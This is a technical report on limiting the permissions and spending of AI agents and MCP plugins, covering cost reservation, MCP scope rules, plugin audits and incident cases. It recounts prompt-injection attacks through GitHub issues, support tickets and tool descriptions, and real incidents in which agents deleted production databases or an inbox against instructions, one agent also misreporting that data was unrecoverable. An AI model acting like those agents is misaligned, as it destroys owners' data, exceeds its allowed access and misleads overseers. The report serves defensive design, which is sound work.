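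A programmer can forget the lock, and the mistake may not show up until several agents run at once. Khan's library is written in Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns a value. Code that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after handing it to another agent does not compile. A correctly locked counter caps spending just as well. Khan also acknowledges that most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such compiler check.

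Zhang's Agent libOS counts every use of a resource against the process that used it and all that process's ancestors. Suppose a coordinator may make 20 calls in total and starts five researchers with a limit of 8 each. When a researcher makes its first call, its own allowance falls to 7 and the coordinator's to 19. If the others have used up the coordinator's allowance, the researcher has to stop even if it has calls left. The five limits add up to 40, but the group can never make more than 20 calls. A busy researcher can use calls that an idle one leaves, up to its own limit of 8.

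Agents in Agent libOS can save their state and later start a copy from it. To stop them from getting a fresh budget this way, the system reserves the copy's budget from what its current parent has left. It also keeps budgets separate from permissions, so an operation must both pass the permission checks and fit the budget.

### Reserving the cost before the call

The simplest budget adds up costs as they arrive and blocks further calls once the total reaches the limit. It always allows the call that crosses the limit, so if 5 cents remain and the next call costs 40, the owner overspends by 35. Ten simultaneous calls can all pass the check before any of their costs arrive, and all ten then add to the overspend. According to Khan, the usual spending trackers for agents work this way. Zhang and colleagues propose a cost limit that also blocks only later calls, so the turn that crosses it is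 still charged in full. The overspend is tolerable if single calls are cheap and few run at once.

Reservation sets aside the largest possible cost before the call starts. It works as follows:

1. The host calculates an upper bound from the length of the input, the maximum length of the output and any fee for the tool.
2. If the bound exceeds what remains in the budget, the host refuses the call. Otherwise it deducts the bound and records the reservation.
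3. The host makes the call.
4. When the actual cost is known, the host charges that amount and returns the rest to the budget.

A model call with 30,000 input tokens at $2 per million and at most 4,000 output tokens at $10 per million can cost up to 10 cents, so the host reserves 6 cents for the input and 4 for the output. If the model writes only 500 tokens, the call costs 6.5 cents and the host returns 3.5 to the budget. With 9 cents left, the host would have refused this call, even though 9 cents would have covered it. It could instead lower the maximum output to 3,000 tokens, so that the call costs at most 9 cents.

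A call can fail without a clear result, such as when a payment service carries out a request but loses its connection before answering. Zhang's runtime returns the reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the call may have run and no better measurement exists, the runtime charges the full reserved amount, and it never treats a timeout as proof that nothing happened. It stores the reservation before sending the call, so the record survives a crash. The runtime also offers a quicker check that rejects calls too large for the budget but sets nothing aside, so two simultaneous calls could both pass.

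Reserving the most a call could cost makes some money temporarily unavailable for other calls. Khan's software estimates input tokens mainly from the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved on average 6.2 times the actual cost, though the median was about 2.5. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.1. Counting tokens exactly brought it close to 1 but added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Because the host returns the excess after each call, a generous bound is most restrictive near the end of a budget or when many calls run in parallel. With a $1 budget, calls that cost 2 cents and reservations of 10 cents, only ten calls can run at once, and calls made one at a time stop with 8 cents unspent.

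Reservation protects the budget only if a call can't use more than the amount reserved. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer. According to Khan, providers charge for these reasoning tokens, but the caller's limit on output length doesn't cover them. For such models, he recommends using the provider's settings for the amount of reasoning as the main control, with reservation as a backup. Prices can also change during a session, and the usage that a provider reports may be incomplete. Agent libOS reserves calls and tokens but doesn't claim to measure money, and one recorded call can include several network attempts. An owner who wants a limit in dollars needs a price list and should compare the host's total with the provider's invoice.

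Fees for the tools themselves can be harder to predict, for instance when a database charges by the amount of data it scans. If the service accepts a maximum with each request, the host can reserve that amount. Otherwise, it has to reserve the largest cost it has seen and accept some risk of overspending.

### Processor time as a permission in KeyKOS

KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial applications from 1983, treated the right to use processor time much like the right to open a file. Its programs could do only what their capabilities, called keys, allowed. Hardy (1985) explains in *KeyKOS Architecture* that a program could run only if it had a key to a meter, which counted down as the program used the processor. Agents today usually have the opposite default, since a plugin without a quota can use resources without limit.

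Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues point out in *Security in KeyKOS* that a meter key let its holder use processor time but not change the limit. The holder could create further meters below its own and give them to other programs. Every meter in the chain above a running program recorded its use, and any of them could stop it. Agent libOS now applies the same rule to agents. Similarly, KeyKOS programs obtained storage from a "bank", which could have subordinate banks with their own limits, and the holder of a bank could reclaim everything the bank had issued.

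When a meter reached zero, the program stopped but lost no data. The system called a separate program, the meter's keeper, and passed it one key to refill the meter and another to restart the stopped program. The keeper's code determined whether to use them. Different meters could have different keepers, so the core of the system contained no fixed policy for when time ran out.

An agent's host can copy this arrangement by pausing the agent, keeping the conversation and letting another component decide whether to grant more budget. It can't copy the metering as directly, because KeyKOS could interrupt a program the moment its time ran out, but a host can't take back a call that a paid service has already accepted. The host has to reserve the cost of such calls beforehand.

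### Setting the numbers

The best guide to how large a quota should be is what normal runs use. For each kind of task, the developer records the number of model calls, the tokens read and written, the cost, the duration, the length of each tool result and the largest number of simultaneous calls. Summarising invoices and repairing a program, for example, need separate records, because a limit high enough for the repair would be far too high for the invoices. Runs that went wrong should not count as normal, since a few runaway sessions would raise the limit intended to stop them.

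The developer then chooses a percentile and a margin. Suppose that 300 invoice runs used a median of 6 model calls, and that 99 per cent used no more than 22. A limit of 22 would interrupt about one normal task in a hundred, or ten a day at a company that runs a thousand a day. The 99th percentile also depends on only about three of the 300 runs, so it could easily be different next month. Adding a 50 per cent margin raises the limit to 33 calls.

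Even if none of *n* normal runs in a trial reaches a limit, the true rate of interruptions may be as high as about 3/*n*, so the trial does not prove that the limit is harmless. Zhang and colleagues apply this rule to 210 runs without a false alarm and get an upper bound of 1.4 per cent. Their cost limit of $0.10 was four times the cost of the most expensive of nine normal sessions ($0.025), but it interfered with legitimate work in a separate test with longer workflows.

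The margin for tokens needs its own calculation because token use grows faster than the number of calls. With the same prompt and result sizes as before, the model reads 275,000 tokens over 22 calls and 594,000 over 33, so a 50% margin on calls more than doubles the tokens. If the developer applies a 50% margin to tokens instead, the budget is 412,500. A session with 1,000-token results can then complete 27 calls before the budget runs out, while one with shorter results can use all 33.

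Four further caps keep a single bad step from consuming the whole allowance:

- **Result size.** A cap on *T* limits what every later call has to read again. Cutting a result can mislead the model, and Khan quotes a maintainer of the agent framework smolagents who refused to do it because it would cause silent errors. The host should therefore mark the cut and tell the model how to request the missing part.
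- **Retries.** If the plugin, the host and the model each make three attempts, one failing request becomes 27. Only one of them should retry, with a growing delay, and it should never repeat a payment whose outcome is unknown.
- **Depth.** Most tasks need no more than one level of sub-agents. Even then, the whole tree needs a common budget.
- **Simultaneous calls.** If a call can use 500 megabytes and the machine can spare four gigabytes, eight calls can run at once.

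A sudden increase in input length is another useful warning. Zhang and colleagues compare the length of each model input with the previous one. Their moderate setting stops the session if the input grows in one step by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first input. With a 2,000-token prompt, a 7,000-token result triggers the rule long before the budget runs out. With the same prompt, a tool that adds 5,000 tokens at every step never triggers it, so limits on the total are still needed.

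Developers also need to repeat the measurements after they change the model, the prompt or the tools. The default limits in agent frameworks are at best a starting point, because the people who set them could not know the task.

### What to do at the limit

When a task reaches its limit, the host can stop it, request a higher limit or have the agent finish with less. The developer should choose in advance, because a host with no instructions will probably return an error, and the model may then retry.

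Stopping is the safest choice for a plugin that spends money or changes data, but it can cause trouble if it comes between two related actions. An agent that loses access to its tools after booking a flight can't book the hotel or cancel the flight. The host should therefore reserve enough budget for a closing step. At the 27th call in the invoice example, the model reads 28,000 tokens, so even a one-sentence final answer requires about that many.

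Asking the user for more budget suits long tasks whose cost nobody could predict. The agent pauses, as a KeyKOS program did, and the user can look at the partial work before deciding. The request should state what the agent has spent, what it has finished and how much more it needs. The spending figures should come from the host's own counters, because hostile text could cause the model to misreport them. If the agent asks too often, users approve requests carelessly, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues propose reducing the number of requests by having the host release more money only after it has verified progress on the task.

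Letting the agent finish with fewer resources works best for tasks such as research, where a partial answer is still useful. When usage reaches a warning level, say 80 per cent of the limit, the host can remove the expensive tools, shorten the results, switch to a cheaper model or tell the agent to write up what it has. The answer must then state what is missing. A summary that covers 9 of 12 invoices without mentioning the other three may be worse than no summary, because the user will assume it is complete.

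The limit for a single task should be well below the monthly limit, so that one hostile email can use up only the budget of the task that reads it. An attacker who sends a hundred such emails can still do considerable damage. A daily limit for each user or each source of incoming work restricts how much of the monthly budget the attacker can spend before somebody notices.

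## What standards specify and what published plugins do

Many hosts and plugins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a requirement in its specification could bring narrow scopes and quotas to many of them at once. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, has rules on both permissions and resource use, some stricter than others. A "must" binds every program that claims to follow the standard, a "should" allows exceptions for a good reason, and a "may" leaves the choice open. The table sorts the main rules by these three terms.

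| Subject | Must | Should | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in general | Nothing | Remote plugins that support it follow MCP's rules | Whether a plugin requires authorisation at all |
| Scopes | The host accepts the plugin's statement of which scopes a call needs | The plugin names those scopes, and the host requests only what it needs | How finely the plugin divides its scopes |
| More scopes during use | Nothing further | The host requests a wider token and limits its attempts | Whether a person approves |
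| Where a token works | The host names the plugin it wants a token for, and the plugin rejects tokens meant for others | Nothing further | What the plugin's own credential for the service behind it allows |
| Confirmation | Nothing | A person can refuse calls, and the host asks before sensitive ones | Which operations are sensitive, and how the host asks |
| Amounts | The plugin limits the rate of calls | The host sets a time limit for each call | All the numbers, and any budget |

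### Local plugins fall outside the scope rules

The rules on scopes and tokens apply to plugins that the host reaches over the web. A local plugin, which runs on the user's computer, should instead take its credentials from its environment, for example by reading an access key that the user has stored in a settings file. The rules do not limit what that key allows.

A local plugin usually has all the rights of the user who runs it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, contrast this with phones, where the operating system isolates apps and checks their permissions while they run. Their example is a plugin presented as a search tool for local documents that could also send away the user's SSH keys, the files that log the user in to other machines. Preventing this requires a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts the plugin off from the rest of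 the computer. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the documentation for three programming hosts, Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot, describes permission controls in the host software or in a sandbox.

MCP also has a feature called Roots, which lets a host tell a plugin which folders to work in. The July release deprecated it. According to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol, Roots will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software shouldn't adopt it. Losing Roots weakens security only slightly, because it only informs the plugin, and a malicious plugin can ignore it. The release also deprecated Sampling, which lets a plugin have the host's model write text. Hosts that leave Sampling out remove one way for plugins to spend the owner's money.

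### Asking for scopes, then asking for more

Suppose a host connects to a remote mail plugin for the first time and sends a request without a token. The plugin rejects the request, and its reply should name the scopes it needs, such as reading mail. The host should then request those scopes from the authorisation server, which issues tokens and, where necessary, asks the user to approve.

If the reply names no scopes, MCP recommends that the host request every scope on a list the plugin publishes. The list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the plugin's developer writes it. A developer who lists reading, sending and deleting will get all three from a host that follows this recommendation.

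Later, the user asks the agent to send the invoice summary to an accountant. The plugin refuses the call because the token covers only reading. Its reply should name all the scopes that the call needs, so that the user doesn't have to approve them one at a time. The plugin may work them out from the call's arguments, so it could ask for access to a single folder if its developer has defined such a scope. The host should then request a token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. If *M* is the set the plugin has just named, then, in the notation used earlier,

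*G*(new) = *G*(old) ∪ *M*.

The host includes its old scopes in the request because the new token replaces the old one, and a host that asked only for permission to send would lose the ability to read. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, a software vendor's account written before the July release, describes an optional setting for hosts that don't keep their earlier scopes, which makes the server add the token's existing scopes to its reply. WunderGraph leaves the setting off by default because MCP's security guidance favours a minimal first set of scopes and precise requests for more. The July version makes the host responsible for remembering its scopes, so the plugin can list just the scopes the current call needs.

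This procedure can expand the grant with each new kind of call but has no step that reduces it. After sending one message to the accountant, the agent can still read private mail and send messages for as long as the token lasts. With both permissions, a hostile invoice could cause the agent to leak the mailbox. A host could instead use a read-only token for most of the work and request a separate, short-lived one for sending. This departs from the recommendation to combine scopes, but that recommendation is a "should", which allows exceptions, and limiting this risk seems a good reason for one.

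Hostile text can also start the procedure by getting the model to attempt a call outside the current scopes. The user's approval is then the main safeguard, but MCP doesn't require the authorisation server to ask the user every time. A host acting for itself, with no user involved, may request more scopes or give up. Any host should retry the call no more than a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent.

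An expiry date would eventually end a grant that has become too broad, but long tasks need lasting access. MCP hosts may request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without the user signing in again. The Agentic AI Foundation, which governs MCP, explains that agents' tasks may run for a long time and need additional privileges as they proceed. In the earlier invoice example, the ten-minute limit would achieve little if the host also held a refresh token that lasted longer.

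OWASP's *MCP02:2025* covers the same growth of permissions over weeks and months, which OWASP calls scope creep. One cause is that developers widen permissions for a test and then ship the change without approval. OWASP recommends that they define the minimum permissions for each agent before deployment and write the policy as code, so that an automatic check can reject changes that violate it. It also recommends that access expire and that agents get extra privileges only when they need them and after approval.

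OWASP also recommends finer scopes. For instance, a coding agent could get permission to change only those branches of a repository whose names begin with "feature/". MCP has no standard list of scopes, so such a scope exists only if the plugin's developer creates it. IntuitionLabs reports that the US National Security Agency has also criticized MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection is set up. A company that lets accountants read invoices and managers delete them may therefore have to set up that rule separately for each plugin.

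### A token that works at one plugin

MCP's strictest rules concern which plugin a token works with. The host must name the plugin when it requests a token, and the plugin must check that the authorisation server issued the token for that plugin. Otherwise, a malicious calendar plugin could send the token it receives to the mail plugin, which might accept it.

A plugin must also not accept or pass on tokens intended for other services. The mail plugin therefore needs a separate credential for the mail service behind it. If that credential belongs to one powerful account, a read-only scope on the host's token protects the mailbox only if the plugin's code enforces that scope. The host can't check this because it never receives the mail service credential.

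The July release also addresses a weakness in how hosts obtain tokens. A host that uses two authorisation servers, one of them run by an attacker, might confuse their replies and send the attacker a code issued by the legitimate server. The host must now record which server it is using and, if the reply names a server, check that the two match before using the code. Servers "should" include their names in replies but don't have to. If the name is missing and the server hasn't announced that it includes one, the host proceeds without the check. A later version is expected to make the name compulsory.

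The Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, so a plugin that must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier for the model to include in later calls. MCP's tool rules describe this identifier as "a name, not a capability", at least for plugins that check who is calling. The plugin should confirm on every call that the caller may use that basket. Without this check, hostile text that supplied another customer's identifier could misdirect the plugin, as the file name BILL misdirected the compiler at Tymshare.

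### Confirmation and rate limits

According to the tool rules, a person should always be able to refuse a call. The host should show which tools the model can use and indicate when one runs. It should ask for confirmation before a sensitive operation and show the user the inputs before sending them. A developer with a good reason can still let a host run jobs overnight without asking anyone and claim that it follows the standard.

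The host can't rely on the plugin to identify sensitive operations. A tool may carry annotations about its behaviour, such as that it only reads data, but the host must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the plugin. Someone on the host's side therefore has to classify the tools, which Iyer and Babu found is harder than it sounds.

The plugin may also adapt its list of tools to the caller's scopes. A caller with a read-only token might never see the sending tool. But a model that doesn't know about the tool can't attempt the call that would start a request for more scopes, so the host needs another way to start that request.

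The Model Context Protocol requires plugins to limit the rate of tool calls, but it gives no number and doesn't specify whether to count calls by user, host or account, so a limit of a million calls a minute would comply. A plugin also can't set a sensible budget for the whole task, because it has no access to the conversation and can't account for the model rereading its 7,000-token result forty times. The host has that information, but the protocol's security rules for tools only call for it to set timeouts, log tool use and check results before passing them to the model. They don't cap the length of results, the number of calls in a task or spending.

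Owners who want tighter limits can add them in a gateway, and the July version makes this easier. A plugin's developer can mark an input so that the host copies its value into a header, where the gateway can read it without opening the message. This works for text, true-or-false values and whole numbers, but not for fractional numbers. If a refund tool expresses amounts in cents, a gateway could refuse refunds above $50. Developers shouldn't mark passwords or personal data, because other machines that handle the request can read its headers.

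Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies such a checkpoint. The gateway has lists of allowed, denied and sensitive tools, and it supports human approval. It also scans results for injected instructions and leaked credentials, and limits each agent's call rate with a sliding window, which counts the calls made in, say, the last 60 seconds. This prevents an agent from using two minutes' allowance within a few seconds, as it could if the limit reset at the start of each calendar minute.

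This limit applies to each agent separately, so the owner also needs one that the agents share. Every call has to go through the gateway, because calls that a host sends to a plugin by another route don't count towards any limit.

### What 2,562 published plugins contain

Li and colleagues collected 2,562 applications from MCP Market, a website that lists MCP plugins. They followed each listing to its source code, removed duplicates and searched the code for calls to functions that use the network, files, memory or the system. System functions include those that start other programs or run operating-system commands.

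The search found network functions in 1,438 applications (56 per cent) and system functions in 1,237 (48 per cent). It found file functions in 613 (24 per cent) and memory functions in 25 (1 per cent). An application can belong to several of these groups.

These figures show what plugins can do, but not how much of it is excess. A plugin that posts messages to a social network has to use the network, and one that runs a programmer's tests has to start other programs. Measuring the excess, *G* \ *N*, requires knowing both what the plugin is granted and what its tasks need, and Li and colleagues measured neither. A local plugin with no file functions in its code may still have permission to open every file the user can open, and an attacker who takes over the plugin can use that permission.

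The figures could help an owner decide what to block, but the owner would have to test each plugin first. If three quarters of plugins contain no file functions, denying those plugins access to the user's files in a sandbox might interfere with very few of them. However, the scanner skipped third-party libraries, where a plugin may do much of its reading and writing. Li and colleagues also give no error rate for their scanner, which can miss functions or flag harmless code.

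They look more closely at three plugins. One of them, blog-publisher, manages a blog by running commands for Git, a program that tracks changes to files. It doesn't check its inputs properly, so an attacker can insert other commands. The plugin clearly has more privilege than it needs, because publishing a post doesn't require the ability to run arbitrary commands. They worry that a malicious operator of the second, twitter-mcp, could alter a post before publishing it. Narrower permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the operator would be abusing a permission the task needs. The third, web-research, raises a similar problem, since its operator could manipulate the search results or record what users ask.

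Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular plugins are riskier, measuring popularity by the stars users give projects on GitHub. Their table lists 1,837 "API calls" for plugins with at most ten stars, far more than for any other group. But the table evidently counts applications, not calls. The group totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study, and the columns for network, system, file and memory functions add up to the numbers of applications given above. The 1,837 therefore shows only that most plugins have few stars. The share of applications in each group that contain a given type of function is more informative.

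| GitHub stars | Applications | Network functions | System functions | File functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| More than 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Popular plugins contain system and file functions more often than less popular ones do, which is the opposite of the pattern Li and colleagues describe. This doesn't make popular plugins more dangerous either, because they probably have more code and so are more likely to contain at least one such function.

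In their comparison by subject, Li and colleagues say developer tools use sensitive functions most intensively, with 626 "calls", but this figure also appears to be a number of applications. About 54 per cent of developer tools contain system functions, compared with 81 per cent of security and testing plugins.

Another limitation is that the sample came from a single marketplace, where a listing is weak evidence of use. Almost three quarters of the applications have ten stars or fewer, and many may have hardly any users. The survey counts every application equally, even though the ten most popular plugins may well run on more computers than all the applications with ten stars or fewer combined.

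### Running a plugin to see what it does

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that searches a plugin's Python code and tool descriptions for suspicious words and patterns. Reading source code can't show which functions a plugin uses when someone calls it, so the program also runs the plugin in a sandbox and sends it hostile inputs, such as a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. During this test, a monitor in the operating system's core records which commands the plugin runs, which files it opens and which network connections it makes.

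Huang and colleagues tried both methods on nine plugins that a security firm had built with deliberate flaws. The code search flagged the two written in Python but missed the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. The test run flagged all nine.

This favours test runs, but the trial included no harmless plugins. A program that raised an alarm for every plugin would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the seven JavaScript plugins received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated software packages. The monitor may have recorded something that all five do when they start, rather than their particular flaws. Running the same test on a few ordinary JavaScript plugins would show whether it did.

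In a larger test, Huang and colleagues ran their program on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks on 45 real MCP servers. The attacks hide instructions in tool descriptions. The program flagged 367 samples (75 per cent). They report that it detected 100 per cent of samples with explicit signs of a risky capability, but this result is of little use to a buyer because an attacker will try to avoid such signs. Although the collection consists of attacks, the program rated 92 per cent of the results as low risk. An owner who blocked only plugins rated high or critical would have let all of those through.

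Neither method can determine whether a capability is excessive. In one scenario that Huang and colleagues describe, a developer has written a plugin to read local financial reports, and the program flags its ability to read files as a high risk. The plugin needs that ability, so the flag alone doesn't help, but the accompanying advice to limit access to the folder it needs does. Otherwise the program gives generic advice, and it doesn't produce settings that a developer could apply directly.

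This kind of audit works best as a list of questions for a reviewer who knows the plugin's purpose. The reviewer can compare each capability with the plugin's tasks and remove any the tasks don't require. A test run misses functions that its inputs never trigger, and a malicious plugin could behave well until the test is over.

### Looking for resource limits in code

Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of denial of wallet appears earlier, looked for signs that published code limits agents' resource use. They scanned 3,830 public repositories containing MCP servers or transport code, which carries messages between hosts and plugins. Only 71 (1.9 per cent) contained any visible sign of a resource safeguard, and none contained all four kinds that the scan looked for. They checked a sample of the classifications by hand and re-examined some repositories where the scan had found nothing.

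This result may overstate the danger, because the scan looked mostly at plugins and many of the limits belong elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should control how much text returns to the model and how much a session may cost, and their own defence runs in the host. A plugin with no budget in its code may be safe with a host that stops spending at $2, but the scan can't detect such a host.

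Even limits on the plugin's side may not appear in its repository, because an operator can set a rate limit in a gateway or a cloud provider's control panel, and the service behind the plugin may have its own limits. The scan therefore can't show how many operators obey MCP's rule on rate limiting. It does show that someone who downloads a typical plugin shouldn't expect the code to include a safeguard, and may have none at all if their host sets no limits either.

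AgentDoS, a study of agents themselves, covers some of what the scan leaves out. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it found 36 flaws that let an attacker exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents. It used directed grey-box fuzzing, which generates many inputs, observes which parts of the program each one reaches, and changes them to get closer to chosen places in the code, such as a loop that might never end.

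A flaw found this way is stronger evidence than a missing word in a repository, because the fuzzer has to find an input that triggers it. But 20 agents are a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all open-source agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with such flaws would run from about 56 to 94 per cent. The figure may not apply to commercial agents at all. The four agents without a reported flaw could also have some, since a fuzzer can't try every input. And an owner may run a flawed agent in a container with strict limits on memory and processor time, or with a spending cap at the model provider. The flaw would still interrupt the agent's work, but those limits would cap the damage.

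## Incidents caused by permissions a tool did not need

Unlike a count of the functions in a plugin's code, incident reports can show which functions cause harm in use, because each report connects a particular permission to a particular loss. In two of the six cases below, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves, and the other four affected real users.

| Case | Demonstration or damage | Smallest grant that would have done | Effect on the harm |
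|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub plugin, May 2025 | Researchers' demonstration | Access to one public repository | Prevents the leak |
| Supabase plugin, 2025 | Researchers' demonstration | Reading the tables that hold support tickets | Prevents the leak |
| Replit agent, July 2025 | Actual damage, later reversed | Changes to a development copy only | Prevents the direct deletion |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Actual damage, later reversed | Access to the test environment only | Prevents the deletion |
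| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Actual damage | Reading only, until the owner approves a list | Prevents the unapproved deletions |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Actual attack | Sending mail, which the task needed anyway | None |

### Tokens that covered too much data

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The test user had both public and private code repositories on GitHub, and the agent's token gave it access to all of them. The attacker posted an issue in a public repository, as any GitHub user can, asking for more information about the repository's author. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues there, the agent read the private repositories and put what it found, including the user's salary, into a pull request (a proposed change) that anyone could read.

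The task needed permission to read issues and propose changes in one public repository. GitHub lets users restrict a token to chosen repositories, and it would have refused to return the private files if the token had covered only the public one. The agent might still have followed the attacker's instructions, but it would have had only public material to publish.

Making a separate token for each repository is tedious for somebody who works on twenty of them. Invariant Labs suggested limiting the agent to one repository per session, which the host could enforce while the session runs. Nobody has to predict which repository the agent will use. However, the rule interferes with legitimate tasks that involve two repositories, such as updating a program together with a library it depends on.

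The security company General Analysis showed in 2025 how a support ticket could be used to steal a company's access keys. Its researchers built a small support application on Supabase in which support staff could read and answer tickets but couldn't open the table that held the keys. A developer on the same project used Cursor, a coding assistant, with Supabase's plugin. The plugin connected as service_role, an identity that bypasses the database's rules about who may see which rows. The attacker wrote a ticket that told the assistant to copy the keys into the ticket's own message thread. When the developer asked to see the latest tickets, the assistant copied the keys into the thread, and the attacker could read them by reloading the page.

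The developer's request required only permission to read the ticket tables. With that permission alone, the assistant could not have read the keys or written them anywhere. General Analysis recommended the plugin's read-only mode, which is a weaker limit. It blocks the route used in the demonstration, but the assistant can still read the keys, and an agent that also has a mail plugin could send them out.

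*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list, recommends read-only tools and requests made inside the user's own scoped identity. Scoping matters in the Supabase case because the developer was entitled to read every table, so a plugin with all the developer's permissions could have leaked the keys just as easily. Acting under the user's identity keeps that user from reading other people's data, but it doesn't stop a stranger's ticket from exposing the user's own data.

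### Agents that could delete live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent several days building an application by chatting with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not to change anything without his permission. It nevertheless deleted the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, but he tried to restore the data and succeeded.

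No attacker was involved. The agent had write access to the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. To build the application, the agent needed write access only to a development copy, and during the freeze it needed no write access. Enforcing either limit would have prevented this deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

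Having the agent work on a copy of the database still leaves some risk, because changes eventually have to reach the live one. If the agent writes a faulty update and the owner releases it without reading it, the update can still delete live records. The owner can at least test the update on the copy first.

The PocketOS case shows that separating testing from production isn't enough if an agent can find a credential for production. PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production data. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The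 volume turned out to hold the production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so a single call deleted both. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane said he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Nobody had decided to let the agent delete anything in production, but an agent that can read a token has that token's permissions, whatever the owner intended. A review that lists only the plugins someone deliberately connected will therefore miss some of the agent's permissions.

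Either of two restrictions would have prevented the deletion. Crane could have run the agent in a sandbox that contained only the files and credentials for staging, or the token could have been limited to domain operations, which by his account Railway didn't offer. When a service doesn't offer narrow tokens, the owner can use only the sandbox of these two options. Backups stored elsewhere would have reduced the harm, because PocketOS could have restored its data without waiting for Railway.

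### An instruction used as a permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted messages from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

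By her account, the same arrangement had worked on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and its text filled the space available for the model's input. The host then compacted the conversation into a shorter summary, a routine measure for saving tokens, and the summary left out the instruction to wait, which had been the safeguard.

The agent only needed to read messages to make suggestions, so a read-only token would have prevented the unapproved deletions, regardless of what the summary left out. After Yue had approved a list, the host could have given the agent permission to delete only the messages on that list. A quota would only have reduced the damage. With a limit of five deletions a minute, Yue would still have lost about fifteen messages if she had needed three minutes to reach the computer.

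In her trial on the practice inbox, the agent had the same permissions as in the real task, but the trial never produced enough text to trigger compaction. A successful trial on a small amount of data is weak evidence that an agent will keep following an instruction throughout a long session.

### A harmful action inside the task's permissions

Least privilege would not have stopped postmark-mcp, an unofficial plugin that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. In September 2025 the company Koi Security reported that the plugin's first fifteen versions had worked normally, but that the next one added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an address controlled by the plugin's developer.

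The plugin's only permission was a credential for sending mail, which it needed for its task. A host that checked the recipient of each call would have found only the one the model had written, because the plugin added the hidden copy afterwards. The request that Postmark received, including the hidden copy, was valid and came from a valid account.

An owner who stayed on a reviewed version would not have installed the changed one. A checkpoint between the plugin and Postmark could have blocked the copies by comparing the recipients with those in the original call. A list of permitted recipients would also have blocked them, but it is impractical for a company that writes to new customers every day. Denying the plugin access to files and other accounts would have limited what else it could take, but would not have prevented the loss of the mail.

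Koi Security estimated that about 300 organisations used the plugin, based on roughly 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The figure is therefore a guess at how many organisations were exposed, not a count of victims.

### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 ranking

In the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier editions. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort, as Wilson told ReversingLabs. The votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

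Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's article that quotes the OWASP document at length, gives the same totals and weights. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents.

Published accounts differ on whether practitioners' votes and incident data agreed about excessive agency. Infosecurity Magazine attributes its rise to practitioners' opinion. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) credits both, saying that expert opinion and the data agreed that agentic deployments are where the damage occurs. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide based on the document itself, says OWASP's official reason for the rise is that the damage occurs in agentic deployments.

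Invicti's overview calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry on which votes and incidents fully agree, but its discussion says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Both can be true if sensitive information disclosure had the same rank in each and excessive agency had strong support from each without an exact match. Either way, according to the better-documented accounts, the incidents support excessive agency's rise. That rise has a firmer basis than unbounded consumption's rise of four places, which Help Net Security attributes to practitioners now giving more weight to the exhaustion of resources and money.

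The incidents' contribution to any particular rank is harder to establish. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone. Suppose it came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents. Its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps scores in which prompt injection had a large lead among voters, or adjusted the outcome by judgment.

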